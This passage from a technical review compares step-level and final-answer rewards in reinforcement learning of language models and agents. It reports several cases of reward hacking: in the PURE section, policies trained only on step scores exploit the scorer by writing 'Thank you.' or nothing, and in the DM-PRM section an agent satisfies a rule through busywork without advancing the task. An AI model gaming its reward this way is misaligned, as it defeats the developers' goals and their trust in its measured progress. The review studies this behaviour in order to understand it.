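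The calculation is most damaging when the developer needs one verdict on the whole solution. In training, each step can have its own reward, and a judge that is right 95 per cent of the time pushes the policy in the right direction on 19 steps out of 20. If the errors are random, they average out over many attempts, as the much larger errors of a final-answer reward do. Errors should therefore do lasting harm mainly when they are systematic, as when a PRM consistently overrates the same kind of step.

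Some recent evidence suggests that the important steps are hard to recognise. *Beyond Sharpening* (Fan, 2026) tested three kinds of signal for identifying the key steps in small models' solutions: the model's uncertainty about its next token, easily computed features of the text, and simple classifiers applied to the network's internal activity. Given one key step and one ordinary step, these signals ranked the key step higher 51 to 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) reported about 80 to 84 per cent with similar classifiers on a 1-billion-parameter model, but the task was probably easier because the classifiers had to find mistakes that the researchers had planted. Both results are for signals that take little compute, and a large PRM trained on good labels should do better.

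### Room for wrong turns

Moonshot's team argued that a model needs practice at repairing its own mistakes. A reward that penalises every false step may reduce that practice and also train the policy to avoid whole methods that depend on trial and error.

Suppose a policy can use a cautious method that involves no false steps but solves a problem only 30 per cent of the time. It can also use a bolder method, in which it tries an idea that turns out to be false, notices the error and starts again, and this works 60 per cent of the time. If the only reward is 1 for a right answer, the bolder method earns 0.6 on average and the cautious one earns 0.3. If a process reward also subtracts 0.4 for the false step, the bolder method's average falls to 0.2, and training favours the cautious method even though it solves half as many problems.

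The outcome depends on whether the policy gets the 0.4 back when it repairs its mistake. If it does, the averages return to 0.6 and 0.3. Potential-based shaping gives the 0.4 back because its gains and losses cancel, but a PRM trained under the first-mistake convention does not, because it counts the repair as wrong too.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied how final rewards affect a model's decision to change course. In their text game, a key normally opens a chest four times out of five. Occasionally the lock has changed, and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. A failed attempt looks the same whether the key failed by chance or the lock has changed. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million scripted games, then used a version of GRPO that rewarded only getting out of the room.

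For a lock that changes 5 per cent of the time, the best plan is to try the key twice and then switch to the hammer. Before reinforcement learning, the models' probability of choosing the hammer was 22 per cent after one failure and 56 per cent after two. Afterwards, the figures were 10 and 77 per cent. So the models learned from a final reward both to persist and to give up at better moments. A step judge would need the odds to teach the same behaviour, because trying the key a second time is sensible even when it fails.

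This game has only a few moves, so it shows only that the mechanism can work. Full-sized models may not need much training to change course, since *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier findings that base models already backtrack and check their work. If so, a step penalty would do harm by suppressing a behavior the model already has.

The exploration argument counts against rewarding correctness, but not against step rewards in general. Setlur and colleagues credited their progress rewards with *increasing* exploration.

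### Skills the base model already had

If a base model can already solve a problem occasionally, training only has to make the successful attempts more common. A reward based only on whether the final answer is right should be enough for that.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this idea with a measure called pass@k. A model passes a problem if at least one of k attempts is right, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@k for large k shows which problems the model can solve at all. A model that solves a problem 2 per cent of the time has a pass@1 of 2 per cent and a pass@128 of about 92 per cent. If training raises the success rate on one such problem to 60 per cent and lowers it on another to zero, average pass@1 across the two rises from 2 to 30 per cent, but average pass@128 falls from about 92 to 50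 per cent.

Yue and colleagues found roughly this pattern. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, code and visual reasoning, starting from base models for mathematics. The language models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters. The RLVR models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RLVR version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 steadily fell.

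Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores in mathematics, so the team read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the code results, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

The choice of training algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues took the base model's pass@256 as the ceiling and measured how far each trained model's pass@1 fell below it. The gap was roughly 43 points for all six algorithms. Training a small model to imitate a stronger model's solutions did raise its pass@k curve above the base model's, so the ceiling was a limit of the training method rather than of the network.

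### Random rewards

A second result made the final-answer signal look even less important. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with GRPO and replaced rewards based on the answer key with progressively worse ones.

| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
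| Incorrect answers only | 24.1 |
| Random, half of all attempts | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding responses at random produced almost three quarters of the gain from true labels. The effect depended heavily on the model. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B also improved with incorrect labels, but Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed about the same or got worse with spurious rewards, and the OLMo models improved significantly only with correct labels. True labels also had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the models' training data cutoff. The other rewards changed accuracy on that test by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

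Random rewards carry no information about correctness, so something else must determine what training reinforces. In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues point to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20 per cent, a token at 5 per cent can't rise above 6 per cent, while a token at 90 per cent would reach 100 per cent before hitting the limit. Clipping therefore restricts random increases for unlikely tokens but not for likely ones, so training strengthens the model's existing tendencies.

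Qwen2.5-Math already tended to write its reasoning as Python code, though it could not run the code. It used code in 65 per cent of its answers, and 60.9 per cent of those were correct, compared with 28.0 per cent of the rest. Under spurious rewards, the share of answers with code rose above 90 per cent. This increase accounts for only part of the improvement. If every answer had used code and code answers had stayed equally accurate, overall accuracy would have risen by 11.5 points, about half the gain from random rewards.

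Other researchers dispute the cause. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, describes three rival explanations: clipping, contamination and model strength. Contamination means that the model had already seen the test problems. The review reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, shown 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 per cent of them, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that training with spurious rewards makes Qwen2.5 retrieve stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) replies that its training sets do not appear among the model's listed sources, and finds that clipping under random rewards mainly makes the model's output less varied. That reply is about the training problems, so it doesn't settle whether the model had memorised the test problems.

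A simpler objection comes from an online critique of several such papers, in which Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that the starting scores are too low. A model can do badly before training because the prompt is unsuitable, and they say that training should at least raise scores more than a few worked examples in the prompt do.

The effect is not entirely confined to Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern. Apparently, the prompt could elicit useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then strengthened.

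These results make it harder to compare reward schemes. If almost any reward raises a Qwen model's score by 20 points, an experiment on that model alone is weak evidence about whether step rewards or final-answer rewards train models better. On other models and on newer problems, the correct labels clearly mattered, so the results don't show that the reward is unimportant in general.

### Sharpening, and how far it goes

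The sharpening hypothesis is the view that RLVR only concentrates a model on answers it already gives. In November 2026 Fan tested it by sorting a model's errors into four kinds. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MATH-500, before and after 150 steps of GRPO, as percentages of all attempts.

| Error | What would remove it | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips caused by random sampling | Less random sampling | 12.7 | 4.3 |
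| The right answer is the most common one, but this attempt missed it | A majority vote | 16.5 | 11.1 |
| The right answer appears but a wrong one is more common | An answer key | 15.6 | 16.8 |
| The right answer doesn't appear in 16 attempts | Help from outside the model | 16.4 | 16.4 |

All of the improvement came from errors that the model could have avoided without any labels. Fan traces this to the objective itself. Let q(a) be the share of attempts that end in answer a. Then:

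pass@1 = ½ × Brier score + ½ × Σ q(a)²

The Brier score is a standard measure of how well probabilities match the truth. The other term is half the chance that two attempts give the same answer, which grows as the model gives one answer more often, whether or not that answer is correct.

For example, suppose a model can't yet tell two kinds of problem apart. The usual method gives the right answer to 70 per cent of the problems, but a hidden condition changes the answer to the other 30 per cent. The model is right 70 per cent of the time if it always gives the usual answer, but only 58 per cent of the time if it gives the two answers in a 70:30 ratio. Training on single attempts therefore favours always giving the usual answer. The model then stops solving the other problems, so it has no successes from which to learn the difference.

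On Fan's account, assigning credit more finely would not help, because the problem is what training maximises rather than how it divides the credit. One test result is consistent with this. Updating only the tokens where a solution might branch gave 59.0 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 64.1 per cent for ordinary GRPO. But that test changed which tokens the algorithm updated, without adding a step reward that carried new information.

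Much of the apparent improvement in reasoning may come from better presentation. Fan found that a mathematics base model went from 9.4 to 63.4 per cent on MATH-500 in 25 training steps, mostly because it stopped repeating the problem. A model trained to write long chains of thought improved mainly by learning to answer before it reached its length limit. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) distinguishes between gains from finishing in time, answering more reliably and solving new problems. It counts a problem as newly solved only if the base model finishes eight attempts and gets all of them wrong, and it finds few such cases.

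Bangera and Gupta's results were the opposite of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues saw. They followed a small OLMo model through 13 training checkpoints, over which its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent and its pass@256 rose from 94.5 to 96.9. They still call this sharpening, since pass@256 was so high at the start. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) notes that ProRL, which trained language models for longer, also contradicted Yue and colleagues.

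*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) describes a possible reconciliation that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025. It reports that they found real gains in ability when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were difficult but not out of reach.

The amount of training may explain much of the disagreement. In the chest-and-key game, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues made the switch to the hammer rare in the scripted games. Reinforcement learning then usually taught the switch for all nine test rules or for none. The result depended on the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. With about 35 such groups, half the runs learned to switch. When the switch was too rare for the available training, none of 90 runs learned it, and training made it rarer. With eight times as much training,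 most runs were expected to learn it, and at four and eight times the original amount, 15 out of 20 did.

The threshold of 35 applies to tiny models in one game, but counting the groups that contain a success also helps to compare larger runs. Suppose a useful new method succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. About four of the 4,800 groups of eight attempts in Fan's run would contain a success, compared with about 530 of the roughly 333,000 groups of 16 in R1-Zero's. A large developer may therefore be able to train a model to use a method that seems unlearnable in an academic experiment, so the small-model evidence supports sharpening only for training runs of about academic size.

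### Learning step rewards from totals

These experiments do not settle whether final-answer rewards are weaker in principle. Jia and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, final-answer rewards are not much weaker. In their setting, a developer has a fixed collection of attempts, each with one total score, and wants a reward for every step. The developer chooses step rewards whose sums match the totals as closely as possible. This is like working out grocery prices from receipts that list the items but give only the total price, which is possible if people buy the same items in different combinations.

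Their main theorem bounds the error when the developer uses these step rewards to evaluate a new policy:

|estimated total − true total| ≲ H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

H is the number of steps, n is the number of attempts in the data, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the small probability that the bound fails. The sign ≲ means that the bound holds up to a constant factor. For a fixed error, the amount of data grows with H³, so a chain ten times as long may need a thousand times as many attempts. This growth is large, but it is polynomial rather than exponential. In this sense, learning from final-answer feedback is statistically no harder than learning from step feedback.

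C measures coverage. For each situation and action, a ratio is calculated by dividing how often the new policy reaches that situation and takes that action by how often this happens in the data. C is the largest of these ratios, so it is small if the data contains plenty of examples of everything the new policy does.

The result depends mainly on the assumption that C is moderate. Suppose an attempt has 50 steps with two options each. The old policy chooses at random, and the new one always picks the better option. If a situation is described only by the step number, the new policy takes each action at most twice as often as the old one, and C is 2. If the description includes every earlier choice, C is 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion. The second case applies to language models, because each token depends on the whole text so far. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that in this setting their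 measure essentially reduces to coverage of whole attempts, which can be exponentially worse.

The argument can still hold if the base model is good. Suppose the base model solves a problem 2 per cent of the time, and training yields a policy that produces only those correct solutions, in the same proportions as before. Each correct solution is then 50 times as common, so C is at most 50 however long the solutions are. If the base model succeeds once in a billion attempts, C can be a billion. Under this theory, final-answer rewards are efficient where the base model already has a reasonable chance of success, which fits the sharpening results well.

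Another of their theorems concerns step rewards built from final answers. Take any policy μ, and let A^μ be a step's advantage under μ, the measure of progress that Setlur and colleagues used. For any other policy π:

success of π − success of μ = expected sum of A^μ over π's steps

Since μ's success is a constant, the policy that collects the most advantage also succeeds most often. Any policy's advantage function can therefore serve as a process reward without changing which policy is best. Rewarding the chance of success after each step, which Math-Shepherd's labels estimate, can change which policy is best. Jia and colleagues construct a case in which summing those chances leads to a policy that scores at least a third of a point below the best one on a scale from 0 to 1. The padding failure is a similar problem seen in practice. The theorem does not guarantee that every choice of μ will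 make learning faster, and Setlur and colleagues found that very weak and very strong ones did not help.

Jia and colleagues assumed that the data had already been collected. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studied a learner that gathers its own. Under a similar coverage condition, it again found final-answer rewards almost as efficient as step rewards. It also found two-step problems, with a reward that is a curved function of d features, where the number of attempts needed grows roughly with d² under step rewards but exponentially in d when the learner sees only the total. Final-answer rewards can therefore be inefficient even on short chains, because the total can hide how a complicated reward divides between the steps.

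### Emadi's critical horizon

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, reaches a much gloomier conclusion for long chains. The argument treats reasoning as a sequence of states, such as "sound so far" and "broken", and asks how well the final answer can reveal whether step t was good. Each later step blurs the evidence. If a fraction of at most η survives each step, then:

signal at the end ≤ η^(H − t) × signal at step t

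Suppose that each later step has a 10 per cent chance of breaking sound reasoning and the same chance of repairing broken reasoning. Then η is (1 − 2 × 0.1)² = 0.64, so about 1 per cent of the signal is left after ten more steps, and a developer needs almost a hundred times as many attempts to detect the difference. After 50 more steps, the developer needs about five billion times as many.

Turning the formula round gives the critical horizon, the greatest distance from the end at which n final results can still reveal whether a step was good:

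critical horizon ≈ ln(n × signal at step t) / ln(1/η)

With a million results and an initial signal of 0.1, the horizon is about 110 steps at η = 0.9 and about 32 at η = 0.7. Doubling the number of results adds only 6.6 steps at η = 0.9. Extra attempts at the same problem help even less, because they tend to share mistakes. If their results have a correlation of 0.2, a group of 16 attempts provides only as much information as four independent ones, and no group, however large, provides more than five would.

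Emadi attributes the conflict with Jia and colleagues to their coverage assumption, which keeps C bounded. In Emadi's setting, C grows exponentially with the length of the chain. The two results also address different questions. Jia and colleagues guarantee that the fitted step rewards give the right *total* for a policy, which can hold even if the rewards for single steps are wrong, as long as the errors cancel, while Emadi asks whether a particular step was sound.

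How much the fading matters depends on its cause. In the example with η = 0.64, later steps repair mistakes as often as they make them, so an error made 50 steps before the end has almost no effect on the answer. Failing to detect that error matters little to a developer who wants only right answers, but a lot to one who wants sound reasoning. The signal can also be weak because later steps often fail. If any mistake makes the final answer wrong and each of the next 50 steps is right 95 per cent of the time, a correct early step leads to a right answer about 8 per cent of the time and an incorrect one never does. The early step is then crucial, but the model has few successes to learn from.

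The bound also assumes that the learner can judge a step only from what follows it. A language model uses the same parameters for every step, so it can learn to multiply correctly near the end of a solution, or in a short problem, and apply the skill at the start of a long one. This kind of transfer occurred in one run of the game with the chest, where the model learned to switch tools on a rule where it had never tried switching during training. Such transfer probably helps explain how R1-Zero improved at reasoning thousands of tokens long, though it can't help with a kind of step that occurs only early in long attempts.

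When a task is longer than the horizon, Emadi proposes checking the work at intervals. Each check gives a fresh signal, so only the longest unchecked stretch has to fit within the horizon. Even spacing is best when every step degrades the signal equally. A 300-step agent run would need at least two intermediate checks with a horizon of 110 steps and nine with a horizon of 32, still far fewer than a score for every step. A coding agent can get some of these checks from a rule, by running tests on each part of a program as it finishes that part.

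## 2025 to 2026: step-level rewards in small models and agents

Academic teams kept working on step scores after DeepSeek gave up on them, and since early 2025 several have got better results with them than with final-answer rewards alone. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. The methods score steps in quite different ways, but most of the successful ones also use final results, either to train the step scores or to limit what a policy can gain by exploiting them.

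### PRIME: token rewards learned from final answers

A fixed process reward model (PRM) becomes less reliable as the policy changes, and retraining it normally requires new step labels. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for these labels by using a reward model that is trained only on whether final answers are correct but still scores every token.

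Their method, PRIME, builds on *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* and uses two copies of one language model. The reference copy stays fixed. The reward copy learns to give right solutions a higher probability than the reference does, and wrong solutions a lower one. The reward for a whole solution is:

r(solution) = β × log [π_reward(solution) / π_reference(solution)]

where β is a constant, 0.05 in the experiments. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each token, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token:

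r(token) = β × log [π_reward(token | text so far) / π_reference(token | text so far)]

If the reward copy gives a token a probability of 60 per cent and the reference gives it 30 per cent, the token receives a reward of about +0.035. If the probabilities are 10 and 40 per cent respectively, the reward is about −0.069. The reward copy learns from many solutions how to divide the total reward among tokens, without labels for individual tokens.

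In each round, the policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems and a program checks the answers. The results update both the reward model and the policy. The policy's advantage combines the answer check with the token rewards. Updating the reward model was essential. When the team trained one beforehand on 500,000 extra solutions and then froze it, it started out accurate but got steadily worse at telling the policy's right solutions from its wrong ones. Reward models that kept learning got better at this.

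The PRIME run and the outcome-only run started from the same fine-tuned copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The outcome-only run lasted 240 steps and the PRIME run 592, so the fair comparison is at step 240, when PRIME averaged 41.0 per cent on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks. The paper reports an average of 36.9 for the outcome-only run, but the seven scores it lists average 38.1, so the gain is about 3 points rather than 4. The gain was largest on MATH-500, where PRIME scored 78.2 per cent against 73.2, while the two runs tied on AIME. The 6.9 per cent improvement that Cui and colleagues highlight is in the reward during training. PRIME reached the outcome-only run's final training reward in 40 per cent as many steps. The size of the gain is uncertain because this is one comparison, on a model family in which even random rewards have raised scores.

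The answer check is the only source of information about correctness for PRIME's reward model. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* reports that adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to this kind of reward model did not improve it further. That may be because those labels also came from an answer key. Human judgements of whether each step was sound might have added something.

### PURE: human step labels and a few verified answers

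In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM on the human judgements in OpenAI's PRM800K dataset. They scored each solution by its worst step instead of summing the step scores, which removes the reward for padding a solution with extra steps. They used this method, PURE, to train policies on about 8,000 MATH problems with three different rewards: the answer check alone, step scores alone, or step scores on every problem plus the answer check on a random tenth. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

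| Starting model | Before training | Answer check | Step scores | Step scores + a tenth of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

(The paper prints 49.3 for step scores alone on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the five scores behind that figure average 48.3.)

The combination beat the answer check by 2.7 to 5.0 points while using a tenth of the answers. AMC23, a test with 40 questions, accounts for 4.5 points of the 5-point gain, because the combination got nine more questions right. The smaller gains on the other two models are spread more evenly and are more convincing, although Cheng and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run, which raises every method's scores somewhat. The runs with step scores also reached the answer-check run's accuracy on MATH-500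 in about 30 per cent of the training steps.

Every run that used only step scores eventually led to reward hacking, which in one run began at training step 270. The policies learned to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to write nothing. The PRM scores text from left to right, so it gave these openings high scores even though no solution followed. Using verified answers on a tenth of the problems held off the hacking. A problem's text doesn't indicate whether it has a verified answer, so a trick that fails on the problems with verified answers presumably becomes less likely on all of them.

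Training sometimes collapsed even with the verified answers included. When the team summed the step scores, training collapsed by step 25. In another run, they doubled the weight of the step scores, and the policy began to write long, repetitive solutions that the answer check marked as correct. The PRM didn't penalise the repetition either, because its training data contained nothing like it, and training collapsed within five updates.

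PURE relies much less on outcomes than PRIME does. Most of PURE's training signal comes from human judgements of correctness, and it checks final answers on only a sample of problems.

### Centring step scores on the outcome

A PRM can give high scores to a fluent solution with a wrong answer. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, April 2026) addresses this problem with a method called PROGRS. PROGRS averages the step scores into one score per solution, with a penalty when neighbouring steps score very differently. It then subtracts the average score of the group's wrong solutions from each wrong solution's score, and leaves the scores of right solutions unchanged.

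In one example, the model had to maximise a fraction in four variables. It assumed without justification that all four were equal and got 3/4, when the true maximum is about 0.81. The PRM gave this tidy but wrong solution a score of 0.736. Subtracting 0.643, the average score of the group's wrong solutions, reduced the solution's bonus to 0.093. Wrong solutions can still rank above or below each other, but their PRM bonuses average zero.

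With eight attempts per problem, PROGRS raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to 74.9 per cent on MATH-500. Outcome-only training reached 68.4 per cent with eight attempts and 69.7 per cent with sixteen. Without the centring, the same step scores gave 67.8 per cent, slightly below outcome-only training.

The subtraction applies only to wrong attempts, so it increases the penalty for a wrong answer and adds an extra outcome reward. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues describe it as removing noise without changing the average update, which would be true if they subtracted the same number from every attempt. Another of their results fits the interpretation that the method contains an extra reward. When they subtracted the average of the whole group, right and wrong solutions together, accuracy on MATH-500 was 63.8 per cent, against 74.1 for PROGRS with the same four attempts per problem.

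The PRM had 7 billion parameters, far more than the policy it scored. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, PROGRS beat the best outcome-only run on three of six benchmarks and trailed on the other three, including AMC 2023, where it scored 57 per cent against 66. When every attempt in a group fails, which is most likely on the hardest problems, the outcome part of the advantage is zero and only the PRM's ranking determines the update.

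### Rule-checked steps in a very small model

All of these step scores come from trained models. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (July 2026) instead used rules for both kinds of reward. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with GRPO. The outcome reward was 1 for a correct final answer. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, minus a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. They also tried three mixtures of the two rewards. The last two columns cover only 45 of the 1,319 test problems.

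| Reward | Accuracy (%) | Valid reasoning (%) | Steps matching the reference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33.13 | 56 | 79 |
| Steps only | 63.73 | 22 | 64 |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.10 | 60 | 84 |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.40 | – | – |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.30 | – | – |
| Answer only | 53.75 | 40 | 77 |

Rewarding steps gave a large advantage in accuracy, 10 points. But the results table contradicts the abstract's claim that it also produced more valid reasoning and solutions closer to the reference length. The policy trained only on steps had the lowest share of valid solutions, about 10 of 45, compared with 18 for the policy trained on answers. Its solutions were also the furthest from the reference length. Forty-five problems are too few to establish that step rewards harm reasoning, but the results don't support the claim that step rewards improved it.

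The experiment is also not a fully direct test of step rewards. Palandye and colleagues combined the step checks into one number per solution, and GRPO gave that number to every token, so credit assignment was no finer than with an answer check. The gain more likely came from partial credit. When all five attempts at a problem fail, an answer check gives the policy nothing to learn from, but the attempts will usually differ in their share of matching steps, so the policy can still learn from the process reward. The process reward also contained more information, because it drew on full human-written solutions, which normally end with the final answer. The study did not include a policy trained to imitate those solutions, so it is unclear whether reinforcement learning was the best use of them. Matching steps to a reference also penalises correct solutions that use different steps, which may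 matter little in grade-school arithmetic but would matter a lot in harder mathematics.

### Agents that act over many turns

Step-level information should be more useful to agents, whose attempts can easily run past Emadi's critical horizon. In ALFWorld, a standard test environment that simulates a household in text, an agent gets up to 50 steps for a task such as heating a cup and putting it in a cabinet. In WebShop, another standard environment, it searches a simulated shop for a product that fits a description. In the first round of training in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the agent attempted 16 tasks in each environment, eight times each. All eight attempts failed on 9 of the ALFWorld tasks and 14 of the WebShop tasks, so GRPO could learn nothing from them about how to do those tasks.

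Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, a September paper, look for the decision that made the difference and then test it. Their method, PROVER, works on groups where some attempts succeed but fewer than half do:

1. A language model acting as judge compares one successful attempt with the failed ones and picks out up to four consecutive turns that may explain the success.
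2. The system restores the environment to its state just before those turns and lets the current policy finish the task eight times. It does the same from just after them.
3. If the policy succeeds more often from the later point, the difference goes into the advantage of every token in those turns.

If two of eight reruns started before the turns succeed, and six of eight started after them succeed, the bonus is 0.5. The judge only selects which turns to check, and final results determine the credit. The table shows average scores across ALFWorld, WebShop and a question-answering task.

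| Training | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO with extra attempts to match PROVER's | 53.6 | 59.8 |
| Critic's scores used directly as credit | 54.3 | 62.3 |
| PROVER | 59.4 | 64.4 |
| PROVER with randomly chosen turns | – | 59.7 |

Neither extra attempts alone nor testing random turns helped, so the gain depends on the judge finding promising turns. The judge doesn't need to be especially strong, since GPT-5.4-mini led to better policies than the larger GPT-5.4 in all three environments. Using GPT-5.4-mini's opinions directly as credit was less effective on average than checking them.

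Eight reruns give a rough estimate. If the policy succeeds half the time from both points, turns that made no difference still earn a bonus about 40 per cent of the time. PROVER also discards negative estimates, so random error raises the average bonus. With the reruns, each training step took 10 per cent longer than with GRPO on ALFWorld and about 60 per cent longer on the question-answering task.

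The method requires that at least one attempt succeed and that the environment allow the system to go back. Many real tasks won't meet these requirements. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can't take back an email it has sent or restore a file it has deleted.

Sometimes a program can score the steps without any reruns. The final check on a flight booking might test whether the booking went through, stayed within budget and had the right route. *VICT* (2026) traces each condition back to the action that satisfied it and credits that action. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026), a visual agent lists the answers it has not yet ruled out, and the environment computes an exact score for that list.

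### One question per step

Fan and colleagues assign credit without reruns. Their method, DM-PRM, uses Jev 1.13, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability. For each step, they ask Jev whether the step made progress towards completing the task, given everything earlier in the log. They subtract the group average from this probability, divide by the standard deviation, and add the result to the step's ordinary GRPO advantage. Each step gets credit only for itself, so an agent can't increase the reward for its earlier steps by adding easy ones later.

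The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and scoring cost less than $20 per run. On ALFWorld, average success over three training runs rose from 66.3 per cent with GRPO to 90.0 per cent with DM-PRM, and from 63.7 to 92.9 per cent in rooms that had not appeared in training. On WebShop, success rose from 59.1 to 72.2 per cent. These are the largest gains over outcome-only training in any of the agent experiments covered here, though the weak starting policy left plenty of room for improvement. Adding DM-PRM to GraphGPO, which already estimates step credit by comparing attempts that pass through the same state, raised ALFWorld success by only 5.5 points.

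A control experiment replaced the model's answers with a rule. A step scored 0 if it was invalid, had no effect or repeated an earlier step with the same result, and 1 otherwise. After 60 rounds, the policy trained with this rule succeeded on 11.4 per cent of tasks, compared with 37.1 for plain GRPO and 72.1 for DM-PRM. It had learned to look around, check its inventory and examine objects, all of which satisfied the rule without advancing the task. There was only one run per method, but this is an example of a rule being easier to exploit than a learned score. The rule checked only a rough sign of what the developer wanted, whereas an answer key is hard to exploit because it checks for the desired result directly.

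The model's answers could also be misleading. An untrained WebShop agent mostly buys the wrong product, so buying received low scores and searching received high ones, and the policy learned to browse more and buy less. The team fixed this by comparing each step only with others of the same kind, such as purchases with other purchases.

DM-PRM's step scores depend only weakly on outcomes. The scoring model's input log includes whether the attempt succeeded, but the kind of step explains several times more of the variation in scores than the result does. An action with no effect gets the same score in successful and failed attempts. Final results therefore affect training mainly through the separate GRPO term. This weak dependence also makes the method useful when every attempt fails, a case in which PROVER has no signal to use. However, a policy could eventually find steps that the scorer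 rates as progress but that aren't. That did not happen in 150 rounds with a small policy, but much longer training would be a harder test. Jev's training data is also unknown and may well have included material about the two environments, which are widely used.

### A teacher that scores every token

Large developers have also returned to dense scores, through a method called on-policy distillation. In ordinary distillation, a smaller student model imitates text written by a stronger teacher, and so it gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token:

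r(token) = log π_teacher(token | text so far) − log π_student(token | text so far)

If the student gives a token a probability of 40 per cent and the teacher gives it 1 per cent, the reward is about −3.7. If the teacher gives it 60 per cent, the reward is about +0.4. The formula resembles PRIME's, with the teacher in place of the reward copy and the student in place of the reference. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares reinforcement learning on outcomes to playing chess without a coach and hearing only who won, and distillation to having a teacher grade every move.

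On-policy distillation can take far less compute than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab cites results from Alibaba's Qwen team, who started with a distilled model that scored 55.0 per cent on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6 per cent in 17,920 GPU-hours, whereas on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 per cent in 1,800. The comparison leaves out training the teacher, which a developer has to do only once but can't avoid.

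The method has become common. A technical note by Fu, Huang and colleagues lists Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose developers have reported using it or a close variant. A set of personal notes, *On-Policy Distillation (OPD)* (2026), adds DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron-Cascade 2, and describes recipes that use a different teacher for each subject.

A teacher's score measures how closely the student resembles the teacher, not whether the student is correct. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's examples, the student was asked how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan. It treated the question as arithmetic and got the wrong number. The teacher penalised the phrases that first led the student astray but not the wrong answer, which was predictable from the preceding text. Training also doesn't require the student to reach an answer. *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?*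 (2026) recovered the usual gains by training on only the first 10 per cent of each attempt's normal length.

Outcome rewards enter earlier, when the teacher is trained. In one run described in *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on a training system, the teacher was a copy of the student's starting model after five steps of reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward. The student then trained with the task reward set to zero, so everything it learned about right answers came through the teacher's token scores. Oh and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the log-ratio of an action's probabilities after and before this kind of reinforcement learning equals the action's advantage, up to a constant factor. They used the ratio to choose among agents' attempts and locate errors, but didn't train on it. At the start of the Miles run, before the student had changed, the token reward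 was this same ratio, so training the teacher on final answers had, in effect, produced a step scorer as a by-product.

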